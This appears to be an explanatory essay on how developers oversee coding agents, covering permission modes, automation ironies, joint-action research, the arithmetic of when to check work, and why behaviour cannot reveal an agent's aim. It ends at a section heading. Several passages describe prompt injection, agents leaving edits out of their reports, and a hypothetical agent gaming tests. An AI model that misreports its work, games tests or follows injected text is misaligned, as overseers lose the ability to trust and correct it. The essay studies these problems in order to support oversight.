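# How people oversee an AI partner's share of joint work, and how well they understand that partner

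## Who does what when a person works with an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as by running commands or editing files. A person who works with one hands over part of a job, often sees little of how it gets done, and is still responsible for the result. Researchers in psychology, software engineering and human factors (the study of how people and machines work together) have asked whether people know which parts of the work the agent is handling, whether they can predict what it will do, and what happens when they get these things wrong.

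Programmers adopted agents early, so the running example is an invented but ordinary programming case. A developer maintains a web shop's invoicing code, and some invoices come out a cent too high. She asks a coding agent to fix the rounding error in invoice totals. The agent reads a dozen files, edits two of them, runs tests, and reports that it has corrected the rounding and that all tests pass. The developer is the overseer, the person who works with an AI system on a task and is responsible for the AI's part of it. Finding the faulty line, changing it and running the tests are sub-tasks, parts of the joint task that one partner carries out.

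*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines an agent as software that plans and acts on its own towards the user's goals. The study interviewed 17 developers and excluded tools that only complete code as someone types. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes an agent by how it is built, as a large language model joined to ordinary, non-AI components that call and run tools. This description is useful because it separates the model from the program around it, which engineers call a harness. The model produces text, and some of that text is a request to run a tool. The harness checks whether the tool may run, runs it, and passes the result back to the model as text. The model then picks the next step. Fixing a bug may take dozens of turns of this loop.

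### Role, contribution and aim

The developer needs to know three things about her partner: its role (the sub-tasks it has), its contribution (what it actually did), and its aim (the outcome its behaviour tends towards). She can be wrong about any one of these while being right about the others, even though "It's fixing the bug" covers all three.

Suppose she misunderstands the agent's role. Refunds run through separate code with the same rounding fault, and she assumes the agent will correct that too. She has read the changes and knows the refund code is untouched, so she waits for the agent to fix it. But her request never mentioned refunds, and the run is over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, repeats an earlier warning from the researchers Enstrom and Rouse that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how,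 or the pair will have the troubles of a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

She may also be wrong about what the agent contributed. The agent is responsible for the fix and the tests, and its actions do tend towards correct invoices, but it also changed a rounding function that the payroll code uses and left this out of its report. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, in which 62.6 percent of respondents had doubts about actions that agents claimed to be taking. One interviewee had approved an action expecting one thing and watched the agent do another. Another could not see what sub-agents (helper agents to which the main agent passes pieces of the work) were doing. The survey did not measure how often the agents' claims were false.

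A mistake about the aim alone is harder to picture, since she may know every fact about the run. Suppose the agent has exactly the sub-tasks she thinks it has, and she has read each changed line. The new rounding rule gives the right total for every amount in the tests. She concludes that the agent works towards correct invoices, which fits everything she has seen. If training has instead shaped it to make tests pass, her expectation will fail on some later job where the tests cover few cases. "Aim" here means the result the agent's behaviour tends towards across many cases, including cases nobody has run yet, and implies nothing about inner wishes. The record of a single run therefore cannot establish the agent's aim.

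An agent's aim can also change during a run. Michael and Roesner list confusing instructions with data as a basic property of agents, so a sentence someone has planted in a file can redirect an agent that reads it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems. Most of those that state what they guard against treat the agent itself as the adversary, because it can follow injected instructions or make mistakes, rather than because it is malicious.

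### How the developer supervises the run

Supervision starts before the developer makes a request. Many developers keep a file of plain-language instructions in the project that explains how the code fits together, which conventions to follow, and what to leave alone. They can also set permission rules, which look similar but work differently. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules, while instructions shape what the model tries to do without changing what the program allows. An instruction to leave the payroll folder alone therefore only discourages the agent from editing it, whereas a rule that denies edits in that folder prevents them. A developer who confuses the two will think part of the code is out of the agent's reach when it isn't.

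She can then ask for a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent reads and analyses the source files but doesn't change them. Reading the plan is her best chance of catching the misunderstanding about refunds. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also relied on the plan after the run as a faithful account of what the agent had done. But a plan is written before the work and describes the agent's intended role, so it isn't evidence of what the agent contributed.

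During the run, the agent may show permission prompts, which ask the user to allow a single action before the agent carries it out. How many she sees depends on the mode she has picked. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission. The "acceptEdits" mode allows file edits without asking and, despite its name, also allows other file operations, including moving and deleting files. "dontAsk" refuses anything she has not approved in advance, and "bypassPermissions" runs every tool without a prompt. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended toward one of two extremes, either constant prompts, which keep the user in charge but demand a lot of attention, or automatic review by another model, which demands little attention but gives the user little insight or control. The products are closed, so the researchers had to judge them from the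 outside.

The wording of an approval prompt can also mislead. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the model writes the description in the prompt, so a calm reason can accompany a dangerous command. The paper proposes that the harness show its own warning first and the agent's words after it. This only helps if users read the warning, but users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of prompts, according to a figure that Salerno and colleagues cite.

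She can also interrupt the agent. A September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Keyboard shortcuts* lists keys for stopping it, returning code and conversation to an earlier point, and switching on a detailed view of tool use. Unless she switches on that view, she sees a condensed account of the agent's contribution.

After the run, the developer reviews the result, usually through a diff, which lists old lines against new ones. The diff is her best evidence of the agent's contribution, because ordinary software produces it without involving the model. But it covers only changes to files, so it doesn't show whether a command sent data to an outside server. Test results are quicker to read, and some of the developers in the interviews took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right. But passing tests are almost worthless as evidence of the agent's aim, because an agent that was just trying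 to pass the tests would produce the same result. Dhanorkar and colleagues sort all these activities into four forms of oversight (control beforehand, joint planning, monitoring and later review). None of them shows the aim directly, so the developer has to infer it.

### Supervisory control and Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers knew this arrangement decades before language models. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, edited by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), reports on a workshop of nine experts held for the US National Research Council. It describes supervisory control as the work of a person who sets up, monitors and occasionally adjusts a computer that itself runs a process, such as flying an aircraft or operating a power station. The term comes from an analogy with human staff, where a supervisor gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed action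 and send back summaries. The supervisor's work runs in a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning from the experience. A later list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosing problems. The bug fix closely follows this pattern, including the summary at the end.

Sheridan and Hennessy also describe the supervisor's mental model, the working picture of a system that she uses to predict and explain what it does. A mistaken mental model can cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, give the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read files named in a project's .gitignore. That file only tells Git, the version-control program, which files to leave out of the project's history. The agent may still read them, and the user may end up sending passwords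 to an outside company.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why the supervisor's job goes badly. She argued that designers regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Operators need practice to stay able to take over from an automated system. Those who no longer control the process by hand lose their timing. Their knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they gain this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. An expert who has spent years watching may therefore have become a beginner, and has to take over when something is already wrong and the process needs better handling than usual. Operators also need to know what the process is currently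 doing. Manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for this, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained through manual control, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

People also struggle to monitor machines. Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Operators also will not check a machine properly once it has run acceptably for a long time. This is now called automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant,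 usually after it has worked well for a while. Sheridan and Hennessy also described operators exercising control too rarely because the system has always done well. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better than a person, the person has no standard for checking its decisions and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge's five-page argument draws on other people's studies and a little anecdote; she ran no experiment. Some of the studies she cites also favour automation. In one, pilots in a complex cockpit simulator did better with an autopilot, although manual control was better when there was only one thing to control. Still, the argument has lasted, and Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to it in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three domains to find where the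 ironies persisted.

The same argument applies fairly well to the web shop. If the agent fixes the easy bugs, the developer is left with the strange ones, in code she didn't write. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent quite a while on a change about as small as a font size because an agent had written the surrounding code. Unlike the operator of a failing plant, the web shop's developer has time, since a bug fix can wait overnight and she can restore the old version. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. But developers have deadlines, and version control can't undo a leak of customer data.

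### What changes with a learned partner

The controllers Bainbridge wrote about followed rules that engineers had specified, so a puzzled operator could, at least in principle, ask someone to explain them. Sheridan and Hennessy based their remedy on this. They proposed bringing the operator's mental model into line with the designer's and giving operators the reasons behind the design. They acknowledged that designers could also misjudge their own systems.

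A coding agent is a learned partner. Its behaviour comes from training, so no written rule states what it will do. Vendors can document the harness in full and publish statements of how they want their models to behave, but these statements are targets, and nobody can work out from them which line the agent will edit. Michael and Roesner call agents inherently nondeterministic, with an arbitrary range of possible actions. The same request can produce different fixes on different days. The old remedy is much less effective here because the designers also have to run the agent to find out what it will do.

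A vendor can replace the model behind an agent while the screen, the commands and the product's name stay the same. What a developer has learned about where the agent makes mistakes may therefore be false within months, and she may not know that anything changed. One developer in the interviews had not chosen the agent's model; another team had set it up. A long run of good work by the old version is weak evidence about the new one, but it makes people as complacent as if the model had not changed.

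Unlike a boiler controller, which gave readings, a coding agent gives reasons in fluent prose at every stage. Some of this is reasoning text, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer or action. The model that chose the edits also writes the closing report, and nothing guarantees that the report matches the log. Dhanorkar and colleagues found a gap between agents' statements and their actions. One developer estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that the agent was wrong about its own reasons about 10 percent of the time, and so confident that it was impossible to tell when. Most practitioners say they look beyond the closing report. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9 percent said they review the changes by hand, and 67.0 percent said they check the reasoning trace, logs or trajectory. The survey offered those last three as a single option, although the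 software records the logs and the model writes the reasoning trace.

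## What theory says an overseer needs to know

An overseer can't follow everything her partner does, and handing over the work would have little point if she had to. Theories of coordination differ on how much she needs to know. Most of them were first developed to describe people working together, so some of their requirements fit a coding agent badly.

### What each partner has to hold in mind

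The theory that requires the least knowledge of a partner comes from research on joint action, in which two or more people coordinate their actions to change something in the world. *A minimal architecture for joint action* (Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues, 2010) sets out the least a person must have in mind for this to work. In its example, two people lift a picnic basket by its two handles to put it in a car. Each lifter has to represent, or hold in mind, the goal of getting the basket into the car and her own task, which is to raise one handle so that the other person can keep in step. She also has to realise that her own task won't achieve the goal alone. Vesper and colleagues write this as "ME + X", where X is whatever supplies the rest. She doesn't have to represent what X is doing, or think of X as having intentions. They add that representing the partner's task is usually very useful,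 because it lets her predict the partner's next move.

By this standard, the web shop's developer needs to know only that invoices should come out right and that her own task is to make the request and review the result. Much of an agent's appeal is that it lets people off-load thinking in this way. Van der Wel, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *A joint action perspective on embodiment*, point out that, on the minimal view, relying on a partner has this effect because each person represents only the parts of the other's contribution that coordination requires.

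But the minimal standard covers only what a partner needs in order to do her own part, and an overseer is also responsible for the other part. Vesper and colleagues give the example of two expert pianists playing a duet, who need to monitor the music they make together but not necessarily each other's playing. If one of them is teaching the other, she will probably monitor her pupil's playing as well. The developer is in the teacher's position, but running the tests checks only the combined result. Vesper and colleagues also predict that people who monitor only the combined result will miss two errors that cancel out, though they knew of no direct evidence for this. In the invoicing code, the agent might round up in one place to offset old code that rounds down in another, and the totals would be right until somebody fixed one of the two lines.

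The theory is also limited because Vesper and colleagues built it for immediate coordination, such as timing the next note. They say that accounts based on language and intentions suit partners who are apart in time or space. Bütepage and Kragic (2017), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish cooperation from collaboration. Two cooks cooperate if one makes the sauce and the other the vegetables, because each can then work independently. They collaborate if they keep adapting to each other, for instance by cutting enough onions for both. A developer who sends an agent off for an hour is mostly cooperating, so she gets few of the moment-to-moment cues that joint-action theory describes.

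In *Joint Action is a Framework for Understanding Partnerships*, Dawson, Parker and colleagues (2022) applied the minimal scheme to robotic arm prostheses and their controllers. The simplest controller turns muscle signals directly into motor speed. It represents neither a task nor a goal, so they compare it to a tool. They could not settle whether two controllers that use machine learning represent the shared goal. Such a controller may do so if the goal is only to move the arm to a position, but probably doesn't if the goal is to fold a towel. A coding agent raises the same doubt, since "these tests pass" and "customers pay the right amount" are also goals at different levels. The paper is a conceptual analysis, and it says the human represents her own task, the machine's task and the goal. That seems fair for someone who wears the machine and watches it move, but we can't assume it of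 an overseer who is looking elsewhere.

### Knowing the work and knowing the team

Shared mental model theory requires an overseer to know more, because it deals with teams whose members have different jobs. A team has a shared mental model when its members' mental pictures agree well enough for them to coordinate. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1993 synthesis by Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse. Later researchers split it into taskwork (goals, procedures, equipment and constraints) and teamwork (roles, norms, expertise and capabilities). Members don't need identical knowledge. A biologist can leave the statistics to a statistician, as long as she knows who has that expertise and when to call on it.

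This split explains how an expert can oversee badly. The developer who waits for the agent to correct the refund code understands the work well but misunderstands her partner's role. Knowing that role is part of knowing the team, so reading more code would not have helped her.

Lindley and colleagues report that studies of human teams have repeatedly linked shared knowledge with better coordination and performance. With an AI partner, however, the person often learns about the system while the system keeps no model of the person. A developer may therefore have to tell the AI things about herself that a colleague would already know, such as that she never looks at the payroll code and would miss a change there.

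Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, treat coordination as something partners have to keep working at. Beneath it lies what they call a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. They add three requirements:

- Mutual predictability: each partner can form a fair idea of what the others will do, without which nobody can plan her own actions.
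- Directability: each partner can deliberately change what another is doing as conditions change.
- Common ground: the partners share the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they need to understand each other's messages.

Common ground is easy to overestimate. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to make sure. A developer who uses an instruction file to guide an AI model is in the same position. She knows the file is in the project, but not whether the model took account of its line about payroll.

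Directability can partly make up for poor predictability. Klein and colleagues note that a policy makes an agent more predictable in the respects it controls. A developer who has blocked an agent from editing the payroll folder doesn't have to guess whether it will. She still has to predict what the agent will do where the rule doesn't apply. Klein and colleagues also warn that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable.

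They also describe automation that compensates for trouble without showing it, for example when ice on a wing pulls an aircraft to one side. The crew may notice nothing until the system nears its limit, and then take over late and unprepared. So an overseer needs to know both whether the system is succeeding and how hard it is working to do so. A coding agent that gets a test to pass on the ninth attempt, after eight odd patches, may send the same final report as one that fixed the fault straight away.

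In 2004 Klein and colleagues judged that no automation existing or on the horizon could enter fully into the compact people make with each other. Fluent replies make today's agents seem able to do so, but on their own they are poor evidence that agent and user mean the same thing. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and others in which language models produced fewer grounding acts than people did. Speakers use these acts, such as clarifying and acknowledging, to establish that they have understood each other. The models seemed to reply as if common ground already existed, though newer models may do better.

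### When the written goal goes out of date

Lindley and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, argue that shared mental models and common ground decay on work lasting weeks or months, and that written records hide the decay. Goals, plans and specifications stay in the project's files, where agents act on them, while the work changes. They describe a cycle in which partners build a basis for action, act on it, drift apart in how they interpret it, and have to rebuild it.

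They base this on earlier research and three cases. In a scientific team, three members gave three different answers to one question from an agent, and had not known that they disagreed. In a machine-learning team, members thought they had the same objective but held subtly different views of the priorities, and often found this out only at the next meeting. In the researchers' own shared repository, agents consulted the written goals first, but the team's thinking had often changed in conversations and meetings. The repository held 186 transcripts of these.

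So an overseer also has to know whether later work has superseded the agent's goal, whether her colleagues accept that goal, and whether the agent is still fit for the role she gave it. Suppose the developer's instruction file tells the agent to round every invoice line, but at a meeting she attended last month, the accountants decided to round only the total. If she forgot about the file, the agent will follow the old instruction and produce wrong invoices, and checking its work against the file won't reveal the error.

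Because nobody can keep reopening every goal, Lindley and colleagues recommend rebuilding at what they call consequential moments, when someone is about to act on a goal or plan of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Their clearest examples are handing work over and returning to it after a break. The evidence for the framework is thin. The scientific case had four participants, the machine-learning case had seven, and the researchers supplied the third case themselves. They say they have not yet tested it on new work, and it is best read as a plausible hypothesis with good examples.

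### When a check pays

A consequential moment combines doubt with cost, and simple arithmetic can weigh one against the other. Suppose the agent gets a fraction *p* of some kind of job wrong. A check costs *c* and finds a fraction *d* of the errors, and each error that gets through costs *L*. Without a check, a job loses *pL* on average. With a check, it loses *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because the overseer always pays for the check and the errors she misses still do their damage. Checking is cheaper when

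*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

An overseer should check the AI's work when the error rate, times the chance of spotting an error, times the loss an error would cause, outweighs the effort of checking.

In an invented batch of 100 jobs at the web shop, 90 are routine, and the agent gets 2 percent of them wrong. The other 10 are migrations, which change a database's structure and convert the existing records to fit, and the agent gets 30 percent of those wrong. A check takes 5 minutes and finds 80 percent of errors. A missed error wastes 60 minutes, while an error she finds takes no time beyond the check. Checking a job therefore saves time on average when *p*, the chance that the agent got it wrong, is above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or 10.4 percent.

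A developer who has only the agent's overall record sees an average of 4.8 errors per 100 jobs. That is well under the threshold, so she never checks. If she knows the error rate for migrations separately from the rate for other jobs, she checks only the migrations.

| What she checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 288 | 288 |
| Everything | 500 | 58 | 558 |
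| Migrations only | 50 | 144 | 194 |
| Only the jobs that are wrong | 24 | 58 | 82 |

Knowing the two rates saves 94 minutes, about a third of the loss. Both developers apply the rule correctly and have the same agent, so the whole saving comes from knowing better where the agent fails. Checking everything is the worst policy in the table and loses nearly twice as many minutes as checking nothing. The last row shows what she could save if she knew the exact error boundary, the line between the cases the agent gets right and those it gets wrong. Nobody knows that line exactly, and it takes experiments to find out how close people come.

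Whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on how much a missed error would lose. A routine job with a 2 percent error rate is worth checking once a missed error loses more than 312 minutes, so the developer should check a one-line change that could expose customer data even if the agent almost always gets such changes right. The example also slightly overstates the benefit of checking, because it leaves out repair time. If each error takes 20 minutes to fix, finding one saves her only 40 minutes, and the threshold rises to 15.6 percent.

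The quality of the check also matters. Suppose she skims the migrations and finds only 20 percent of the errors. The threshold then rises to 41.7 percent, and checking migrations is no longer worthwhile. Under the rule she would stop checking, although the sensible response is to get better at it. Bainbridge worried that a person has no standard for judging a computer's decisions, which in these terms means that *d* is low.

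The rule also leaves out what an overseer learns from checking. A developer who doesn't yet know that migrations are risky can find out by checking some, even if her current beliefs suggest that no single check is worth the effort. She will need to check more than a handful, because with a true error rate of 30 percent, five migrations in a row will be free of errors about 17 percent of the time. And because her checks miss a fifth of the errors, she will find errors in only 24 percent of migrations on average.

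### How many agents one person can supervise

Every check takes the developer away from something else, perhaps from other agents. Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably after its user last attended to it. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to set it going again. (Their own term is interaction effort, which they treat as roughly the same thing.) One robot takes up a share of her attention equal to interaction time divided by interaction time plus neglect time. Turning that fraction upside down gives the number of robots she can handle, which they call fan-out:

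fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a coding agent works usefully for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the developer's time, she can supervise 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents. While one works, she attends to the other four. This leaves her no free time, so a problem that takes her longer than 5 minutes will keep the other agents waiting.

The estimate falls if she needs time to recall what each agent was doing. If this takes 3 minutes before her 5 minutes of useful work, interaction time becomes 8 minutes and the formula gives 20 ÷ 8 + 1 = 3.5, so she can run three agents. If it takes 5 minutes, the formula gives exactly three. Olsen and Goodrich also expect interaction effort to grow with the number of robots, because the user has more to remember.

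Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) divides interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recovering its context, solving its problem and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part. If the same holds for coding agents, faster typing or dictation will barely raise the number of agents a person can supervise, but a good summary of each agent's status could raise it noticeably.

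Olsen and Wood also found that measuring neglect time in advance consistently overestimated it. They had placed simulated robots at random, given them goals and timed how long they ran. In actual use, people stepped in earlier, because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it with small obstacles. Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, the average time a robot makes progress between commands, and divided that by interaction time. The two formulas agree if the machine keeps working while the user deals with it, as a car keeps moving while the driver steers. If a coding agent stops until its user answers, the "+ 1" disappears. The developer can then oversee four agents rather than five, or two and a half with 3 minutes of recovery.

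Longer unattended runs don't always let one person oversee more agents. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that needs instructions in formal logic, which would run longer alone but take far more effort to instruct. For the developer, a specification that takes 20 minutes to write and allows an hour of unattended work supports 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4 agents, fewer than the short jobs did.

All these figures are probably too high for coding agents. In the simulations, a robot that had stopped making progress stood still, so anyone could see it was stuck, but a coding agent editing the wrong file looks as active as one editing the right file. The developer can also raise her fan-out by skipping checks, and the formula doesn't count the errors that then get through.

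### Why behaviour does not settle the aim

To use the checking rule, the developer estimates an error rate from past jobs. That estimate is unreliable for new kinds of job if the agent was pursuing a different goal from the one she thinks it was.

An overseer might consider two hypotheses about the agent's aim, "fix the bug" and "make the tests pass by any means". On most jobs they predict the same edits, because the easiest way to pass a sound test is to correct the code. Under Bayes' rule, her new odds between the hypotheses are her old odds multiplied by a ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If she starts at nine to one in favour of "fix the bug" and only watches jobs on which both aims make the agent's edits equally probable, the ratio is 1 each time, so her odds will still be nine to one after a thousand jobs.

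The overseer can tell the two aims apart only on a job where they conflict. Suppose a test mistakenly expects a total one cent too high. An agent that aims at correct invoices would leave the code alone and report the faulty test, while an agent that aims to pass the tests would put the extra cent back. If 1 job in 100 is like this, she has a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of seeing at least one in 50 jobs, and she would have to watch about 300 jobs for a 95 percent chance. These figures assume that she follows every job closely. If she reads only ten of the 50 with care, her chance falls below 10 percent.

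The overseer can still learn a little from a clean record. If she doesn't know which jobs would separate the aims but is sure she would notice a cheat, 50 clean jobs raise her odds that the agent has the intended aim from nine to one to about fifteen to one. She can learn more by planting a faulty test, which immediately gives her a job that separates the aims, but only the aims she thought of. The agent's reasoning text might also reveal its aim, if that text reflects what produces its actions. Researchers have had to test by experiment whether it does.

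Mathematical work on inferring goals shows that the problem goes deeper than a shortage of telling cases. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), supposed that an observer knows exactly how the world works and sees an agent behave perfectly for its goal. They described the goal as a reward for each state of the world, and asked which rewards would make the observed behaviour the best possible. If the agent always takes action 1, the rewards *R* must satisfy, for every other action *a*,

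(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

Here *P*₁ and *P*ₐ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the two actions, *I* is the identity matrix, and *γ* discounts later rewards. The term (*I* − *γP*₁)⁻¹*R* is the long-run value of each state if the agent keeps acting as observed. The inequality requires that action 1 never lead, on average, to less valuable states than *a* would. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, because then no action is better than any other. So even perfect behaviour, fully observed, is compatible with having no goal. Ng and Russell narrowed the set of possible rewards by preferring those that make the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives, but that preference comes from the analyst, not the behaviour.

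Real agents also make mistakes, so an observer has to work out how an agent pursues its goal as well as what the goal is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits an agent that pursues a goal perfectly and an agent that has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it. They proved that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because some absurd pairings of a goal and a way of pursuing it are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. The observer also needs assumptions about how the agent turns goals into actions, and these can't come from behaviour alone. When the web shop's agent writes a bad fix that passes every test, it may have aimed for correct invoices and made a mistake, or it may have aimed to pass the tests and succeeded.

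People interpret each other by assuming that the other person thinks much as they do. Klein and colleagues warn that this shortcut doesn't usually work with machines. The proofs show that an overseer can't get the answer from the agent's acts alone, however many she watches. Her guesses may still be useful, because she has other evidence, including what the vendor publishes about training.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of belief and desire would make much of this worry unnecessary. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that having beliefs and desires means being a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. People predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win and will pick good moves, and in Dennett's view there is no further fact about whether it "really" wants to win. A developer whose picture of the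 agent predicts its behaviour well therefore needn't look for a hidden aim behind it.

That seems right for much everyday work. If two accounts of the system's goal predict the same behavior on every job she will ever assign, she has no practical reason to choose between them. But "fix the bug" and "make the tests pass" predict different behavior on 1 job in 100. Dennett's standard also covers what the system would do in situations that haven't come up yet, so a good record on 50 ordinary jobs doesn't meet it.

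How much she should care depends on what happens on the hundredth job. At odds of nine to one, she gives the agent a 10 percent chance of having the wrong aim, which would show on 1 percent of jobs, so *p* is one in a thousand. With the same 5-minute check that finds 80 percent of errors, checking every job for this reason alone would be worthwhile only if each failure did more harm than losing 6,250 minutes of work, or about 104 hours. A wrong cent on an invoice does far less harm than that, but a leak of customer records could easily do more.

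## Experiments on keeping track of the AI's share

The checking rule depends on how often the agent gets things wrong, and an overseer can only estimate that if she knows which parts of the work were the agent's. A developer who thinks the agent's mistakes are her own will rate it too highly. Few experiments on this involve anything like a coding agent. Psychologists have mostly measured reactions in shared tasks where each turn takes a second or two. Other researchers have tested what people remember of work they did with a chatbot, or checked developers' beliefs about how much AI helped them against the time their tasks took.

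### Reactions to a partner's turn

The best-known test is the joint Simon task, which builds on a task for one person. She sits at a screen with a key under each hand and presses the left key for a green circle and the right key for a red one. The circles appear on the left or right at random, so their position doesn't indicate which key is correct. She is still faster when the circle is on the same side as the correct key, which is called the Simon effect. A circle on the left prepares her left hand, and if the circle is red, she has to overcome that preparation before pressing the right key.

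If she has only the right key and presses it for red but does nothing for green, the effect disappears because she no longer has two actions to choose between. If a second person then sits on her left and responds to the green circles, she is again slower when a red circle appears on the left, her partner's side, even though her own instructions haven't changed.

Sebanz, Knoblich and Prinz reported this joint Simon effect in 2003. The review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* (Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) describes the original version, which used pictures of a pointing hand with a red or green ring on its index finger. Participants responded to the ring's colour and were faster when the finger pointed at the button they had to press, both when one person had two buttons and when two people had one each. Many researchers read this as co-representation, or holding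 in mind the partner's part of a task while doing one's own. On this reading, the participant's own plan includes the partner's key press, which competes with her response. The result was striking because joint-action theory treats knowledge of a partner's task as useful but optional, yet people seemed to keep the partner's task in mind even when it only slowed them down.

If a computer partner has the same effect, people might also keep track of an AI system's part automatically. Wen and Hsieh (2015), in *Neuroimaging of the joint Simon effect with believed biological and non-biological co-actors*, tested 36 people in a brain scanner. In one run, participants believed they were sharing the task with a person they had met earlier, who was now outside the room. In another, they knew their partner was a computer. A program made the partner's responses in both runs, after a random delay of 300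 to 450 milliseconds, so only the participants' belief differed. Participants showed the effect with both partners but not when they worked alone. A brain region associated with thinking about other people's beliefs and intentions was more active when they believed the partner was human. However, the difference in the effect between working alone and sharing the task just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), so the evidence is weaker than the separate results suggest.

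Other experiments disagree about whether the belief matters. Tsai and others found the effect only when participants thought their partner was human, but robots have produced it too. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* (Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel, 2019) describes an experiment in which people working beside a robot showed a larger effect if the researchers had described it as autonomous and biologically inspired rather than purely deterministic. In the paper's own experiment, 53 people moved their heads either in time with a robot or out of step with it before sharing the task. Moving in time made no difference to the size of the effect. Sahaï and colleagues suspect that results with machines conflict because the machines range from very simple devices to full humanoid robots. A coding agent has no body, so even consistent robot results might not apply to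 it.

A rival explanation is that any sufficiently noticeable object can produce the effect, even if the person has no idea what her partner is doing. Dolk and colleagues replaced the partner with a Japanese waving cat, a clock or a metronome, and people still showed the effect. On this account, someone alone with one key has no reason to think of it as the right-hand key. If something eye-catching sits on her left, thinking of her response as "right" helps her distinguish it from what is happening there. A circle on the left then conflicts with that response.

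An attention-grabbing object may not explain every result. Miss, Santharuban and colleagues (2026), in *To Merge or not*, used a version of the task in which a sound from the left or right signals which of two drawers to pull for a reward. In earlier experiments with monkeys, the effect appeared when a partner could pull the other drawer and vanished when the partner was present but couldn't reach it, a difference that a noticeable neighbour alone doesn't easily explain. But the same research makes the effect look less like understanding. Among the 30 children aged two to four who completed the tasks, the effect was strongest in the youngest. It also appears in rats, and in the children it was weaker than in the monkeys and didn't depend on how well a child could reason about other people's beliefs.

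A reaction-time effect therefore shows at most that something about the partner has influenced a person's own response, not that she understands the agent's work. A developer could respond a few milliseconds slower on the "agent's side" of a screen without knowing that the agent had edited the payroll code.

Task switching tests more directly whether people hold a partner's rules in mind. Someone who has just judged a figure's colour is slower if she must now judge its shape, and psychologists call this delay a switch cost. Yamaguchi, Wall and Hommel (2016), in *No evidence for shared representations of task sets in joint task switching*, had 56 students work in pairs. A word on the screen told both students whether the next judgement was about colour or shape. Half a second later the figure appeared, with a letter on it that showed whose turn it was. A student who followed her partner's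 turn as if it were her own should have been slower to judge a shape after her partner had judged a colour, but students showed a switch cost only after their own turns.

The partners in the first experiment had used different keys, so Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a second in which one person used both sets. Switch costs appeared whether or not the keys changed, so the change of keys couldn't explain the first experiment's result. Dudarev and Hassin had earlier found switch costs after a partner's turn, but each partner in their experiment kept to one task. Every change of task was therefore also a change of person, and either could have caused the delay.

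The wider evidence for co-representation has also weakened. *What's Shared in Sharing Tasks and Actions?* (Yamaguchi, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) introduced a collection of 13 articles. Six found little evidence of co-representation, and five found it only in certain relationships between the partners. People may still be able to follow a partner's work when they have a reason to. The students in the switching experiment weren't responsible for their partner's answers, whereas an overseer is. But an interface designer shouldn't assume that people will keep track of an agent's part just because they are working alongside it.

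### The feeling of control

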